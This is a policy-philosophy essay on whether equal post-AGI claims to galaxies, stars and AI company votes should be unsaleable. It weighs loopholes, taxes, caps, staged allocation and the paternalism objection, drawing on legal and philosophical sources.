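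The epilogue's plan to reserve a tenth of all resources for people who behaved altruistically might have the opposite effect. Critics expect people to game it, since anyone who wants more galaxies would have a reason to look generous. It would also leave the other nine-tenths for people who had simply become rich.

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that anyone will ever exchange shares in an AI company for moons and galaxies, and attributes the idea to a lack of imagination about the future. If so, the people rushing to get rich are imposing real risks on everyone else for a prize that doesn't exist. A commenter on *Against the permanent underclass* similarly objects to people building a raft for themselves and leaving the majority to sink, and considers this both evil and futile.

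Persuading one founder of this might change little if her rivals kept going. A law that stopped anyone from buying claims with a pre-AGI fortune would remove part of the prize for all of them at once. But they would have to believe the law would last, because a founder who expected a later government to legalise sales would have nearly as much reason to hurry as before.

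## What making claims inalienable would forbid, and what it would cost

To keep a founder from buying 4,000 galaxies, a legislature could forbid all transfers of claims, forbid only sales, or allow sales but limit how much anyone may own. Each rule would block some routes to concentration and leave others open, and some of the rules would be fairly easy to evade.

### Property, liability and inalienability

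Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, sort legal protection into three kinds. Under a property rule, anyone who wants Ana's claim must buy it at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without her consent by paying a price that a court or agency sets, as when a government takes a house to build a road. The claim is inalienable to the extent that the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and seller.

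The same asset can fall under all three rules. In their example, a neighbour can get a man's house only by buying it, the government can take it for compensation, and nobody can validly buy it from him while he is drunk. Similarly, the law could bar private sales of a post-AGI claim but allow the state to purchase it compulsorily, so the holder of an inalienable claim could still lose it.

In 1985 the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman also distinguished sales from gifts. The law lets people sell or give away a bicycle. In most countries they may give away a kidney but not sell it, and they may do neither with a vote. Someone close to bankruptcy may sell her car at a fair price but not give it to her brother, because the gift would leave less for her creditors.

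If the law forbids selling claims but allows gifts, people can disguise a sale as a pair of gifts. For example, Ana could give Ben her claim, and a month later he could give her $10,000. A ban on all transfers would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop Ana from giving a claim to her daughter Mia, who was born too late to receive one.

In July 2026, a critic of the AI 2040 epilogue proposed a near-total ban on transfers. Everyone would get an allocation of space resources that they could not transfer directly or indirectly, which rules out sales, pledges and thousand-year leases. The critic's precedents include Social Security and spendthrift trusts, whose beneficiaries can't sign away payments before receiving them. But those precedents cover streams of money, while the owner of a galaxy also decides what to build there, which gives a buyer more to bargain for.

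Calabresi and Melamed explain why a legislature might forbid a sale instead of taxing it. Suppose a landowner wants to sell to a polluter whose smoke would harm thousands of neighbours. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm. But if the harm is clearly so large that nobody would pay the tax, forbidding the sale saves the expense of calculating it. A ban may also be better when nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm.

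This reasoning supports a ban on selling voting shares in a robot factory, since no tax office could calculate the danger such sales pose to Carla. It does little to support a ban on selling distant galaxies, because those sales hardly threaten her. That ban would have to be justified by fairness to later generations or by the need to protect Ana from her own mistakes.

### Why nobody may sell a vote

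In his 1970 essay "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality", the economist James Tobin thought there was good reason to forbid a rich man from buying a poor man's vote, even though the sale may leave them both better off. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* cites Tobin among the sources of the "plutocracy objection". The rich can better afford to buy votes and the poor have more reason to sell them, so a market would give the rich more political power. They could then use that power to make society still more unequal.

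Votes also concentrate in a way that most goods don't. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models a committee whose members can buy one another's votes before deciding a yes-or-no question by majority. If any trade takes place, one member ends up controlling the decision, because a buyer who stops short of a majority may get nothing for his money and so wants either a majority or no extra votes. In a large enough committee, the market leaves members worse off on average than if they had voted without trading.

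Buying galaxies is different from buying votes. If Ben buys 40 of 100 galaxies, he can use those 40 and the other owners can still use the remaining 60. If he buys 40 of 100 votes, he may have wasted his money, but if he buys 51, he decides everything and the other 49 votes are worthless.

Tobin's essay covered more than votes. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand 2003) explains that Tobin wanted to give poor people cash to spend as they liked, and also to distribute life's essentials equally and outside the market. Wartime food rationing worked roughly this way. Everyone got the same coupons for butter, but the rich could still outbid everyone else for paintings.

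So a claim can be more like a vote or more like property, depending on what it covers. A voting share in an AI company and a kill switch both resemble votes. If staying alive after AGI takes a lot of energy, a claim to one star resembles a ration book. A claim to two distant galaxies is much more like a painting, at least for someone who already has a star.

A legislature could therefore split up the bundle, for example by giving everyone an unsaleable vote in the companies that run the AI and an unsaleable star, and letting them sell the rest. Having to keep the vote might cost sellers little, since voting shares are now only slightly more expensive than non-voting ones, according to Trammell and Ho. But shareholders today can't use their votes to command an army of robots, and the vote could be worth far more after AGI.

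### Ways round a ban

Ana can transfer nearly all of a property's value through a lease while keeping the title. To someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a 99-year lease on a property with a steady rent is worth 99.2 percent as much as owning it forever. To leave half the value with Ana, the law could limit leases to about 14 years. It would also have to cancel any option to renew, because Ben could otherwise ask for seven leases in a row, which would last about 98 years.

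Such a limit could work for processors or land on Earth, but it would make leasing a galaxy pointless, because the lease would expire millions of years before Ben's probe arrived.

People could also get around the ban by borrowing. Suppose Ana's claim pays $10,000 a year, and a lender offers her $150,000 for the next thirty years of payments. A ban on pledges would make that contract unenforceable. But if the lender could sue her for an ordinary debt and empty her bank account after each payment, he wouldn't need a pledge. The law would have to protect the money for some time after it arrived, as American law partly does with Social Security. Ana would then find it harder to borrow for good purposes too, since a bank would hesitate to give her a mortgage based on income it couldn't seize.

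AI could make such promises enforceable without a court. Ana might instruct an AI system to forward every payment to the lender for thirty years and ignore her if she changed her mind. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee that she could always cancel the instruction, and it would need some control over the companies that supply such systems.

Ben could also leave the title and the income with Ana and pay her to use the claim as he wishes. She might agree to vote her shares as he directs, or to fill her galaxy with shrines to him. The secret ballot partly solves this problem in elections, because a buyer who can't check how someone voted has little reason to pay her. Companies could hold secret ballots too, but nobody could hide what someone had built across a galaxy. Regulators would have to read contracts about use and decide which ones handed over too much control. Some would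 be easy to judge, but others would combine a useful service with a transfer of control, as when Ana hires a company to run her galaxy for a million years because she doesn't know how.

The hardest thing to forbid is selling what the claim produces. The July 2026 proposal seems to allow this, because it suggests that people with no other use for their share could mine it and send the output home. A farmer can sell the wheat and keep the field, but a star has limited fuel, so someone who sells all its energy has in effect sold the star. A rule could limit Ana to selling a small percentage of her matter and energy each century. It would also have to stop her from selling future output in advance, because a contract for the next billion years of energy amounts to selling the star.

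Space would make all of this harder to enforce. Forethought notes that a "nightwatchman" AI on each probe would have to prevent violations, because nobody could punish them afterwards across such distances. The AI could probably recognise an armed probe heading for someone else's galaxy. But to enforce a ban on disguised sales, it would have to read private contracts and judge what the parties really meant, which is a much broader power than defending borders.

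A ban that some people evade could still do some good. People in Mexico's ejidos rented and sold plots illegally for decades, but a buyer with no valid title took a risk and presumably paid less. Someone who wanted a billion claims would find it hard to rely on a billion secret agreements, since each holder could break theirs.

### What would stay unequal

Even a ban without loopholes would leave people free to save, invest and trade whatever their claims produced. Suppose the claims provide a share *s* of all income, divided equally, and the remaining income has a Gini coefficient of *G*. Total income then has a Gini coefficient of (1 − *s*)*G*, because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the differences between incomes unchanged but makes them smaller relative to the average.

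If the claims provide 5 percent of income and one person receives all the rest, the Gini coefficient is about 0.95. To keep it below 0.3 with one person still receiving the rest, the claims would have to provide more than 70 percent of all income. Claims to other galaxies would provide no income for the first few million years, so making them inalienable would not reduce income inequality on Earth during that time.

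The prediction that the most patient investors will end up with nearly everything doesn't depend on anyone selling their equal grant. A ban on sales would therefore leave in place the assumptions that *Dos Capital* lists for that prediction. A large recurring tax would remove one of them, the assumption that governments never redistribute very much.

A ban on selling claims that still lets people sell the output might not even equalise how long they live, which was the main reason for the July 2026 proposal. If Ana sells her energy every year and Ben stores it, he can outlive her although each still holds one claim. To prevent that, the law would have to let people use their energy only on themselves, so they would own an enormous resource that they couldn't exchange for anything.

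### Trades that would not happen

Suppose nine billion people would sell their claims for $1,000 each, and another billion would pay $10,000 for each claim they could get. Free sale would produce gains of $81 trillion, split between buyers and sellers according to the price. A ban would prevent these gains, and some of the people it stopped from selling would be those who most needed the cash. It would also forbid the Milky Way trade, in which most people give up distant galaxies they don't want.

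A ban would also make identical claims less equal in value to their holders. Ana's galaxy is worth at least its market price to her if she can sell it. Under a ban, it may be worth almost nothing to her, while an identical one is worth a great deal to a neighbour who has always wanted to settle a galaxy. Calabresi and Melamed similarly point out that in a society where everyone has the same amount of money and the right to make noise, someone who loves noise is better off than a hermit who loves silence.

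Another drawback is that nobody could buy control of a badly run company and replace its executives. The executives might support the ban and say they wanted to protect the public. Calabresi and Melamed warn that people sometimes defend a limit on sales as good for the seller when its real purpose is to benefit somebody else. Their example is a zoning law that preserves open space, supposedly to make the poor happier, while raising the price of housing in the suburbs.

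### Paying for things everyone wants

Many people might like the universe to contain flourishing civilisations they will never visit, even if each cares far more about her own projects. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. In its example, a million people own one galaxy each. An owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which are worth 1,000 to her and nothing to anyone else, or with something worth 1 to everyone. If the owners act alone, each chooses the simulations and gets 1,000, whereas each would get a million if they all made the good that everyone values.

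Each person, however, would do even better by letting the others contribute. Someone who broke the agreement while everyone else kept it would get 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from her own, or 1,000,999 in all. Forethought had hoped AI could solve this problem through voluntary contracts but found it surprisingly difficult. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute to it.

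One solution would be for each owner to give her galaxy permanently to a common trust, on condition that all the others did the same. A strict ban on transfers would prevent this. Owners could still promise to use their galaxies for the common purpose, but if long-term promises about use were also unenforceable, any owner could withdraw whenever she liked.

Free sale can also destroy the same bargain, though, by leaving too few owners, whereas a ban would keep the number of owners high. If the million galaxies belonged to 100 people, each could get 10 million by filling her 10,000 galaxies with herself, but only a million by joining the others. With the values in this example, each owner does better by cooperating only if there are more than 1,000 equal owners.

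Forethought thinks the most promising arrangement is widely spread power under a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It warns against a future in which individuals have complete control over their resources and can't be made to contribute. So if legislators make claims inalienable, they should probably still allow taxes on them and perhaps transfers into common trusts. Even then, some people might contribute no more than before. Forethought notes that human behaviour today fits a model in which people spend a fixed share of their resources on each kind of good, whatever it costs.

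### A star with ten billion owners

In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described shops in Moscow that stood empty while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and organisations had rights over each shop, and any of them could block the others from using it. Goldstein and Salib cite Heller's work when they warn against dividing space into very small holdings. They think clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of rights tend to work best, even when the rights go to whoever arrives first.

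The problem grows quickly with the number of owners. If a project needs the consent of 1,000 people and each is 99.9 percent likely to agree, the chance that all agree is about 37 percent. With 10,000 owners, it is less than one in 20,000. Some owners would refuse because they disliked the project, and others because they expected a bribe.

Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining easier, but that doesn't help if the law forbids the trade. Planners would then have to make the initial division usable without trade, either by giving out whole galaxies or by letting owners who share a galaxy decide how to use it by a two-thirds vote.

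A liability rule is another possibility. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn a tract with many owners into a park. The land is worth $8 million to the owners, and the park would be worth $10 million to the townspeople. Persuading the owners to name honest prices and the townspeople to pay their share would cost $1.5 million, so the park would still be worth building. But if officials could do the valuations for less than that, compulsory purchase at a price they set would be better. An official price may ignore how attached someone is to her land, though. An owner who would not have sold for less than $12,000 may get $10,000 because her neighbours sold for that.

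Fennell (2009) suggests in *Adjusting Alienability* that partial limits on transfer can also reduce holdouts, because they influence who acquires property. A speculator might buy a star on a planned route only to demand a ransom from the travellers. If he couldn't resell it or charge them, he would have no reason to buy it.

### Waiting periods and sales that people can undo

A waiting period stops panic selling and sales to cover next month's rent. It works only if the law cancels advance contracts. Otherwise, Ben could pay Ana on the first day for a claim she would hand over in twenty years. Ana could still sell everything once the period ended, so a waiting period offers no lasting protection against concentration. The delay might even help the buyers. If their wealth grew by 7 percent a year and the holders' by 5 percent, the ratio of the buyers' wealth to the holders' would rise by about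 46 percent over twenty years. A generous dividend could reverse this by making the holders' wealth grow faster than the buyers'.

Another option is to let people sell and later change their minds. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, describe a rule under which an owner may transfer what she owns but keeps a right to revoke the transfer without penalty, and can't waive that right. Suppose Ana sells Ben her claim for $10,000 and may undo the sale within ten years by returning the money. She takes the claim back if its price rises to $30,000, and keeps the cash if it falls to $3,000. Ben bears all the risk of a fall and gets none of the gain from a rise during those ten years, so he would offer less than he would in an ordinary sale.

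This would protect Ana if she sold in ignorance, but not if she sold because she was poor, since she would probably have spent the money. It would also discourage Ben from building anything until the ten years were over. That hardly matters for a galaxy that no probe can reach for millions of years, so the period there could be much longer.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982 from a state investment fund that began with part of the state's oil revenue. The first dividend was $1,000, and the one for 2022 was $3,284. Residents may spend the money however they like, but the state owns the investments, so no one can acquire other Alaskans' shares of the fund. Someone who wastes this year's dividend will still get next year's.

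The dividend also works well for newcomers. A child born in Alaska qualifies after a short time, and someone who moves there qualifies after a full calendar year. The state originally planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the United States Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982. Under this system, Mia would have her own dividend, whatever her mother had done with hers. Alaska Native corporation shares, by contrast, originally went only to people who were alive when the law took effect.

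The main danger comes from the government. In 2016 Alaska's governor, facing a large deficit, cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. The 2025 dividend was low again, at $1,000, although the fund held more than $100,000 per resident. The dividends shrank because politicians decided to spend more of the fund's earnings on other things, not because anyone had bought the Alaskans' claims. That may have been reasonable, since residents also benefit from schools and roads, but such a cut would hurt people with no wages to fall back on much more.

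Legislators could allow a little more freedom than Alaska does by letting people sell a few years of income at a time. If Ana's claim pays $10,000 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, selling five years of payments would bring her about $43,000, a little over a fifth of the value of the whole claim. She could cover an emergency and would have her full income back in the sixth year. The rule would have to stop her from selling the next five years before the first five were over.

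If people have a claim only to the income from capital, the state or a fund manager still has to control the capital itself. Whoever captured the fund would control everyone's share at once, which would be much easier than buying ten billion claims.

### Caps and taxes

With ten billion claims and a cap of 100 per person, there must be at least 100 million owners. *How to make the future better* suggests similar rules for space, including banning anyone from owning more than a certain quantity of resources and requiring several countries to approve a claim before anyone makes it.

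A cap would stop a single collector from buying up everything, but Ana could still sell her only claim and end up with none. Someone who wanted more than 100 claims might hold the extra ones through relatives, companies or AI systems, so officials would have to find out who controlled each holding. Several owners just below the limit could also act together, as the Czech investment funds could. A cap would be easiest to enforce if a public register listed every owner and every contract about how to vote or use a claim.

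A recurring tax deals better with slow accumulation. Suppose everyone pays a fraction *τ* of her wealth each year and gets back an equal share of the proceeds. Let *x* be Ben's wealth as a multiple of the average. Without the tax, his wealth would grow *d* faster than the average each year, because he saves more or invests better. With it, his multiple changes by about (*d* − *τ*)*x* + *τ* a year. The multiple settles at *τ*/(*τ* − *d*) if *τ* is larger than *d*, and otherwise never stops growing.

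If Ben spends two percentage points less of his wealth each year than almost everyone else, *d* is 2 percent. He would eventually be three times as rich as the average person under a tax of 3 percent, five times as rich under 2.5 percent, and 21 times as rich under 2.1 percent. A small mistake in setting the rate can therefore greatly change how rich he ends up. If big investors also earn higher returns, the rate has to be higher still.

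Such a tax would counteract the effects of saving, luck and high returns, which a ban on sales would not. It would give Ana an income even if she had sold everything. It wouldn't prevent someone from briefly buying control of an important company, because a tax of 3 percent a year takes decades to reduce a fortune much. The owner of a claim that yields nothing for millions of years could avoid a forced sale like those on the reservations by paying in small fractions of the claim or deferring the tax until the claim produced something.

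### Leaving most of it for later

The AI 2040 supplement also mentions staged allocation, which might hand out 10 percent of resources now, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium. If Ana sells her share of the first round and regrets it, she will get another in the second. Mia will get a share in the second round even though her mother sold hers in the first. A founder with a huge pre-AGI fortune could buy at most a tenth of the universe at the start, as long as the law prevented people from selling their places in later rounds.

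Waiting would lose very little in most rounds. By a common estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable resources out of range each year, or around four galaxies out of 20 billion. A wait of a thousand years would lose about 4,000 galaxies. But if each date were ten times as far off as the one before, the tenth round would come after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies would be out of reach. Somebody would have to settle them earlier and hold them in trust, or the rounds would have to come closer together.

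The July 2026 proposal also suggests allocating space by distance. People would first divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth, then a later process would assign the next 1,000 light-years, and so on. A probe from Earth would need at least 1,000 years to leave the first region, so planners could spend centuries on the rules for the second without delaying anyone. They could also correct mistakes between rounds. For example, if someone had made a billion copies of himself to collect a billion shares, the next round could count them all as one person.

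Making the first arrangement temporary has a precedent. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions end after a set period unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join because the original terms were temporary.

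Staged allocation does little to prevent concentration within each round. If people can sell freely, the buyers from the first round may return with more money and buy the shares from the second round too. They may also decide against a second round. A group that owned everything within 1,000 light-years would control the places from which most probes set out, and could take the next region instead of waiting for ten billion people to receive equal shares of it. The first round therefore needs a cap or a limit on sales more than the later ones do.

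## Whether banning sales is paternalistic

A limit on sales that stops Ben from buying claims also stops Ana from selling hers. Suppose she is forty, has a comfortable income, and has spent a year researching what her two galaxies might be worth. She has no plans for them and would like a house by the sea. Ben offers a fair price, and her AI adviser finds nothing wrong with the contract. An official forbids the sale and tells her she will be better off keeping the galaxies. She could fairly reply that she knows her own life much better than he does.

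Ackerman and Alstott (2004), in *Why Stakeholding?*, make a similar objection to basic income. They would give every American $80,000 at the age of 21, to spend as they like. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs would instead pay everyone a regular income and forbid them to borrow against it. Ackerman and Alstott compare his plan to a spendthrift trust. An uncle who doubts his nephew's judgement might set one up so that the nephew can get the money only if a trustee agrees. But the uncle is judging someone he knows, while Van Parijs's rule would cover everybody. Ackerman and Alstott think it demeans citizens to presume that they are all spendthrifts, and a ban on selling galaxies seems to presume the same about Ana.

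### What makes an interference paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, describes paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only her own good. (Ronald Dworkin, who devised the clamshell auction, is a different philosopher.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it more exactly. An official acts paternalistically towards Ana if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her.

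An inalienable claim does not obviously interfere with anyone's liberty. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to use it for her. She had no legal right to the money, and he does not seem to have restricted her freedom. Legislators could say the same about giving Ana a galaxy without the right to sell it. But this answer fails if justice already entitled her to an equal share, as many supporters of an equal division believe. The legislators would then have withheld part of what they owed her because they didn't trust her with it.

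The word "only" in the definition also matters. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law on the ground that injured riders might become a public expense. He found the reasoning dubious, but it shows that one person can support a law for a paternalistic reason and another for a different reason. So we can't tell whether a ban on sales is paternalistic until we know why people want it.

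A ban meant for Ana's own good also restricts Ben, whom it isn't meant to protect. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and thinks it may need a stronger justification, because Ben loses some of his freedom for a purpose that isn't his own good.

### Choices that are not really one's own

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg tries to separate acceptable protection from the kind that Ana resents. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Feinberg would follow the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill and let him. The purpose of stopping him is to find out whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise.

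Feinberg imagines three patients who ask a doctor for a harmful drug. The first wrongly believes it is harmless. The doctor may refuse him, since he isn't choosing the harm he would suffer. The second says he wants to be harmed, which is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong with him until he shows otherwise. The third understands the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the danger is like that of smoking, Feinberg would let him take the drug, though the state could keep warning him and perhaps tax the drug.

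Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not truly theirs, while hard paternalism overrides choices that are. If Ana sells because she has mistaken a rich galaxy for an empty one, a soft paternalist can delay the sale until she knows the facts. If she simply prefers the house, only a hard paternalist would stop her.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or harder to undo. Permanently selling everything one owns would therefore need much better evidence of consent than selling a bicycle. But once the seller's choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg would not let the criminal law stop the sale, however much the seller stood to lose.

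Arneson thinks it fanatical to hold that no benefit to a person could ever justify even the slightest coercion. That seems right about seat-belt laws, which barely inconvenience drivers and may save their lives. But it gives little support to a ban on selling galaxies. A driver who has to wear a belt can still drive wherever he likes, whereas if Ana has no use for her galaxies, the ban removes nearly all their value to her.

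### Mistakes about money

Trammell and Ho worry that former wage earners might mishandle their money. What to do about this depends on the kind of mistake they make. Dworkin points out that a smoker may not know the risks, may know them and be unable to stop, or may know them and give a distant danger too little weight. Information is enough for the first smoker. Coercion could help the second stop, which he already wants to do. Coercing the third is the hardest to justify because he doesn't want to stop, though he might if he weighed the danger properly.

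Upbringing makes some people much more likely to make such mistakes. *The Citizen's Stake and Paternalism* (White, 2004) argues that children in wealthy families learn how to manage assets and plan ahead, while children in families without assets get less practice at this. Someone who wastes a grant may therefore be partly a victim of bad luck. White's first remedy is teaching these skills. Some American schemes match poor people's savings, for example by adding $2 to every $1, and require them to attend classes on money. In one survey, 85 percent of the participants who replied said the classes had helped them save more. People often say this about classes, so it is weak evidence, but another study found that savings rose with hours of teaching, up to a point.

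Arneson has a more troubling argument for coercion, which is that a strict rule against paternalism favours people who have less need of help. People who choose badly would often gain from protection that those who choose well don't need, and they tend to be worse off already.

Suppose nine people in ten would gain $5,000 by selling their claims, while the tenth would lose $60,000 by selling foolishly. Allowing sales would then leave people $1,500 worse off on average, and all the losses would fall on those who sold foolishly. But if teaching and advice led half of the foolish sellers to gain $5,000 instead, people would gain $1,750 on average. That would weaken the case for a ban, though someone who gives priority to the worst off might still favour it.

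Dworkin would require a government to prove that the harm is serious and likely, and to use the least restrictive remedy that works, even if it is expensive. A permanent ban would have trouble meeting that test. Habits formed under wage labour may fade after a few decades, but the ban would still apply to people who had never earned a wage. It could also force people to keep claims that were about to become worthless.

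### When the buyer has a better AI

Ben's AI might persuade Ana to sell without lying to her. It could learn from ten million earlier conversations which arguments work on people like her, and make its offer on an evening when she is lonely. The sale would rank as less than fully voluntary on Feinberg's scale, because excitement and clouded judgement make a choice less voluntary even without force or fraud.

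Ana's own AI adviser could remove much of this disadvantage. It could check Ben's facts, ask his rivals for bids, and point out that he always calls late at night. With an adviser as capable as Ben's negotiator, Ana might understand the deal better than most people today understand their mortgages. But the adviser would have to be loyal to her, and one company might run both her adviser and Ben's negotiator. When people sell their injury settlements, advice does little to protect them if the buyer pays for it.

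She might also follow advice she can't check. This needn't make her consent worthless, since patients consent to operations they couldn't explain. It matters more whether the adviser started from what she wanted or talked her into wanting something else.

Suppose instead that Ana's adviser tells her the claim is worth ten times Ben's offer, and she doesn't believe it. In Feinberg's example, the state backs the doctor over the patient on a question of medical fact, so the state might likewise delay Ana's sale. The comparison is imperfect, because no adviser can know what a galaxy will be worth in a century as surely as a doctor can know what a poison does. If Ana believes her adviser and wants the money anyway, Feinberg's reason for stopping her no longer applies.

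A very long life creates a difficulty that good advice may not solve. Suppose Ana gets an offer every day and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of accepting one she would normally refuse. The chance that she refuses every offer for ten years is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6 percent, so she will almost certainly sell. If the daily chance were only one in 100,000, she would be about as likely to sell within a thousand years.

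This is a good reason not to let a single "yes" complete a sale, but it doesn't require a ban. The law could make a sale valid only if Ana agreed to the same offer on three separate days. If her lapses were independent, the chance of lapsing on all three days would be one in a billion for each offer, and even ten years of daily offers would be very unlikely to produce a sale she didn't want. The days would have to be far enough apart that one bad month couldn't include all three.

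### Selling oneself and selling a galaxy

Mill opposed coercing competent adults for their own good, but he made an exception for someone who wants to sell himself into slavery. In a passage Dworkin quotes, Mill argues that we normally let people choose for themselves out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in one act. He concludes that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

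Dworkin thinks part of this argument is wrong. He agrees that once the man is a slave, his staying is no evidence that he wants to stay. But the question for the law is whether to allow the original choice, which the man made freely and which may have been in his interest. Dworkin's main reason for not allowing it is to preserve the man's ability to make choices later. This supports a narrow principle that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person herself.

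Selling a distant galaxy hardly reduces that range. Ana can still move house, change her religion or quarrel with Ben, and she has more money. She has given up only a galaxy that she could not have reached for millions of years.

Selling the claim that provides a person's whole income is much closer to Mill's case. White imagines an eighteen-year-old who loses her entire grant within weeks, mostly in a casino. The only work she can find is with a nightclub owner who knows she is desperate, pays her very little and interferes in her private life. White argues that her foolishness does not make his treatment acceptable. After AGI she might not find even this job, and would then have to live on whatever the state or a rich patron chose to give her.

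Another passage in Mill applies better to claims on the distant future. He usually trusts people to judge their own interests, but less so when they decide irrevocably what will be best for them far in the future, because they can't base that judgement on experience. Nobody has owned a galaxy or lived for a thousand years, so Ana may well be wrong to think she will never want hers. But the official who wants to stop her lacks that experience too. And if she regrets the sale, she may be able to buy another galaxy, provided she has saved the money and prices haven't risen too far.

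Dworkin suggests that reasonable people would accept some paternalistic laws as insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He doesn't think irreversibility alone is enough, since someone who learns chess may find it hard to give up, but the game won't ruin her life. Even for suicide, he thinks people would have reason to accept an enforced delay but not a complete ban. If a delay is enough for suicide, it is hard to see why selling a spare galaxy would need a permanent ban.

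### Someone who will live for thousands of years

At forty, Ana may be deciding for herself at 3,000. Feinberg thinks she has the authority to do so. Arneson illustrates this view with young people who start smoking because they like the image, although they know that older people tend to regret it. Their future regret does not make the choice less voluntary now. Similarly, a debt that someone takes on at 25 still binds her at 45, even if she then thinks it was unwise.

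It is less clear that the same rule should hold over three thousand years. If the older Ana remembers nothing of being forty and shares none of her tastes from that age, she may be more like a distant descendant than the same person. Protecting her from the sale would then mean protecting one person from another, which isn't paternalism. But the change would be gradual, and good records or an improved memory might keep the older Ana closely connected to the younger one.

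Even if the older Ana counts as someone else, she doesn't necessarily need the galaxy. A guaranteed income would probably do her more good, and if the younger Ana invested the money from the sale, the older one would have that too.

The appeal to later selves also has no obvious stopping point. If Ana's interests at age 3,000 are a reason to stop her from selling at 40, her interests at 6,000 are a reason to stop her at 3,000. She would never be allowed to sell as long as she expected to go on living.

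### A stake or an income for life

Ackerman and Alstott's dispute with Van Parijs is the closest existing debate about whether to let people cash in an equal share. Ackerman and Alstott suppose that $80,000 would buy an income of $400 a month for life from an insurance company. Their plan gives people the $80,000, so anyone who prefers the income can buy it, whereas Van Parijs's plan pays the income and doesn't let people exchange it for the $80,000.

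Their main example is a young man who needs $20,000 to train as a car mechanic. His payments are $4,800 a year, so he would have to save all of them for more than four years. If banks may not lend against his future payments, he might go to a loan shark, who charges far more because loan sharks can't use the courts and have to hire thugs to collect. The ban would then make him a criminal for borrowing money to learn a trade.

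Van Parijs accepts that his rule is "mildly paternalistic". White quotes him as wanting people to have real freedom throughout their lives, not only at the start, and as comparing the rule to the ban on giving up self-ownership. He assumes that everyone in their right mind would want to protect their older self from their younger self's weak will. White similarly thinks a restriction is justified if all citizens, thinking soberly about their own good, would accept it as insurance.

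It is doubtful that all citizens would ask to be barred from selling their claims. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who knew the Sirens' song would enchant him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Odysseus gave that order himself, but Van Parijs only supposes that citizens would give a similar one. A less presumptuous law could let each person lock her own claim against sale if she feared a weak moment. Claims could also start out locked, as long as their owners could unlock them, since many people never change a default. This would protect most people who worry that they might sell, while leaving everyone else free to do so.

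Ackerman and Alstott are less opposed to restrictions than they sound. They would pay the $80,000 in four yearly instalments, and give people who haven't finished high school only the interest. They would also provide a pension from age 65 and forbid young people to cash it in. White replies that someone who wastes her stake at 21 would still have more than forty years to suffer for it.

White therefore proposes combining the two plans. For example, each person might have £30,000 for approved investments such as training or a new business, plus £20,000 that she could draw as income in hard times, up to £8,000 a year. But someone could still spend the £30,000 on a sensible course and find that nobody wanted the skill any more. An income for life would protect her against that.

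AGI would weaken both sides' best arguments. If machines repair cars, training as a mechanic is no longer a good reason to give someone a lump sum, though he might still want one for a house or a long journey. Ackerman and Alstott also say that someone who gambles her stake away should get only a bare minimum and should work if she wants more, but that answer fails if nobody will hire her.

Of the two changes, the loss of work seems more important, because it removes the usual way to recover from a mistake. That loss is a fairly good paternalistic reason to make a basic income inalienable, but not to stop people from selling what they own beyond that.

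### A ban that the sellers would vote for

Some restrictions give people what they want for themselves. Dworkin's example is a law that limits the working week to forty hours. All the employees might prefer shorter hours, even though each would gain by working longer if the others didn't. Mill argued that such laws do not overrule people's judgement of their own interests, because they allow people to act on a judgement they can act on only together.

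Sales of claims could work in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people hold one claim each. Anyone who sells gains 10, but every sale costs each of the other 999 people 0.02, perhaps because it gives a buyer a little more power over them. Ana's result depends on what the others do:

| Others who sell | Ana keeps her claim | Ana sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 500 | −10 | 0 |
| 999 | −19.98 | −9.98 |

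Ana is 10 better off if she sells, whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so they all sell, and each ends up 9.98 worse off than if nobody had. No one has made a mistake, and even a good adviser would tell each of them to sell. If they voted beforehand on a ban that covered everyone, all 1,000 would have reason to support it. Ana could rationally vote for the ban and still sell if it failed.

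Whether such a ban is a good idea depends on what the 0.02 represents. If it is a loss of political power, as with voting shares in a company that builds armed robots, everyone has a reason to prevent it. But it might only be a fall in the price that other holders can get for their claims. Feinberg gives the example of competing firms that would all earn more if someone forced them to produce less. Their customers would pay higher prices, and a ban on selling claims could similarly benefit holders at the expense of buyers.

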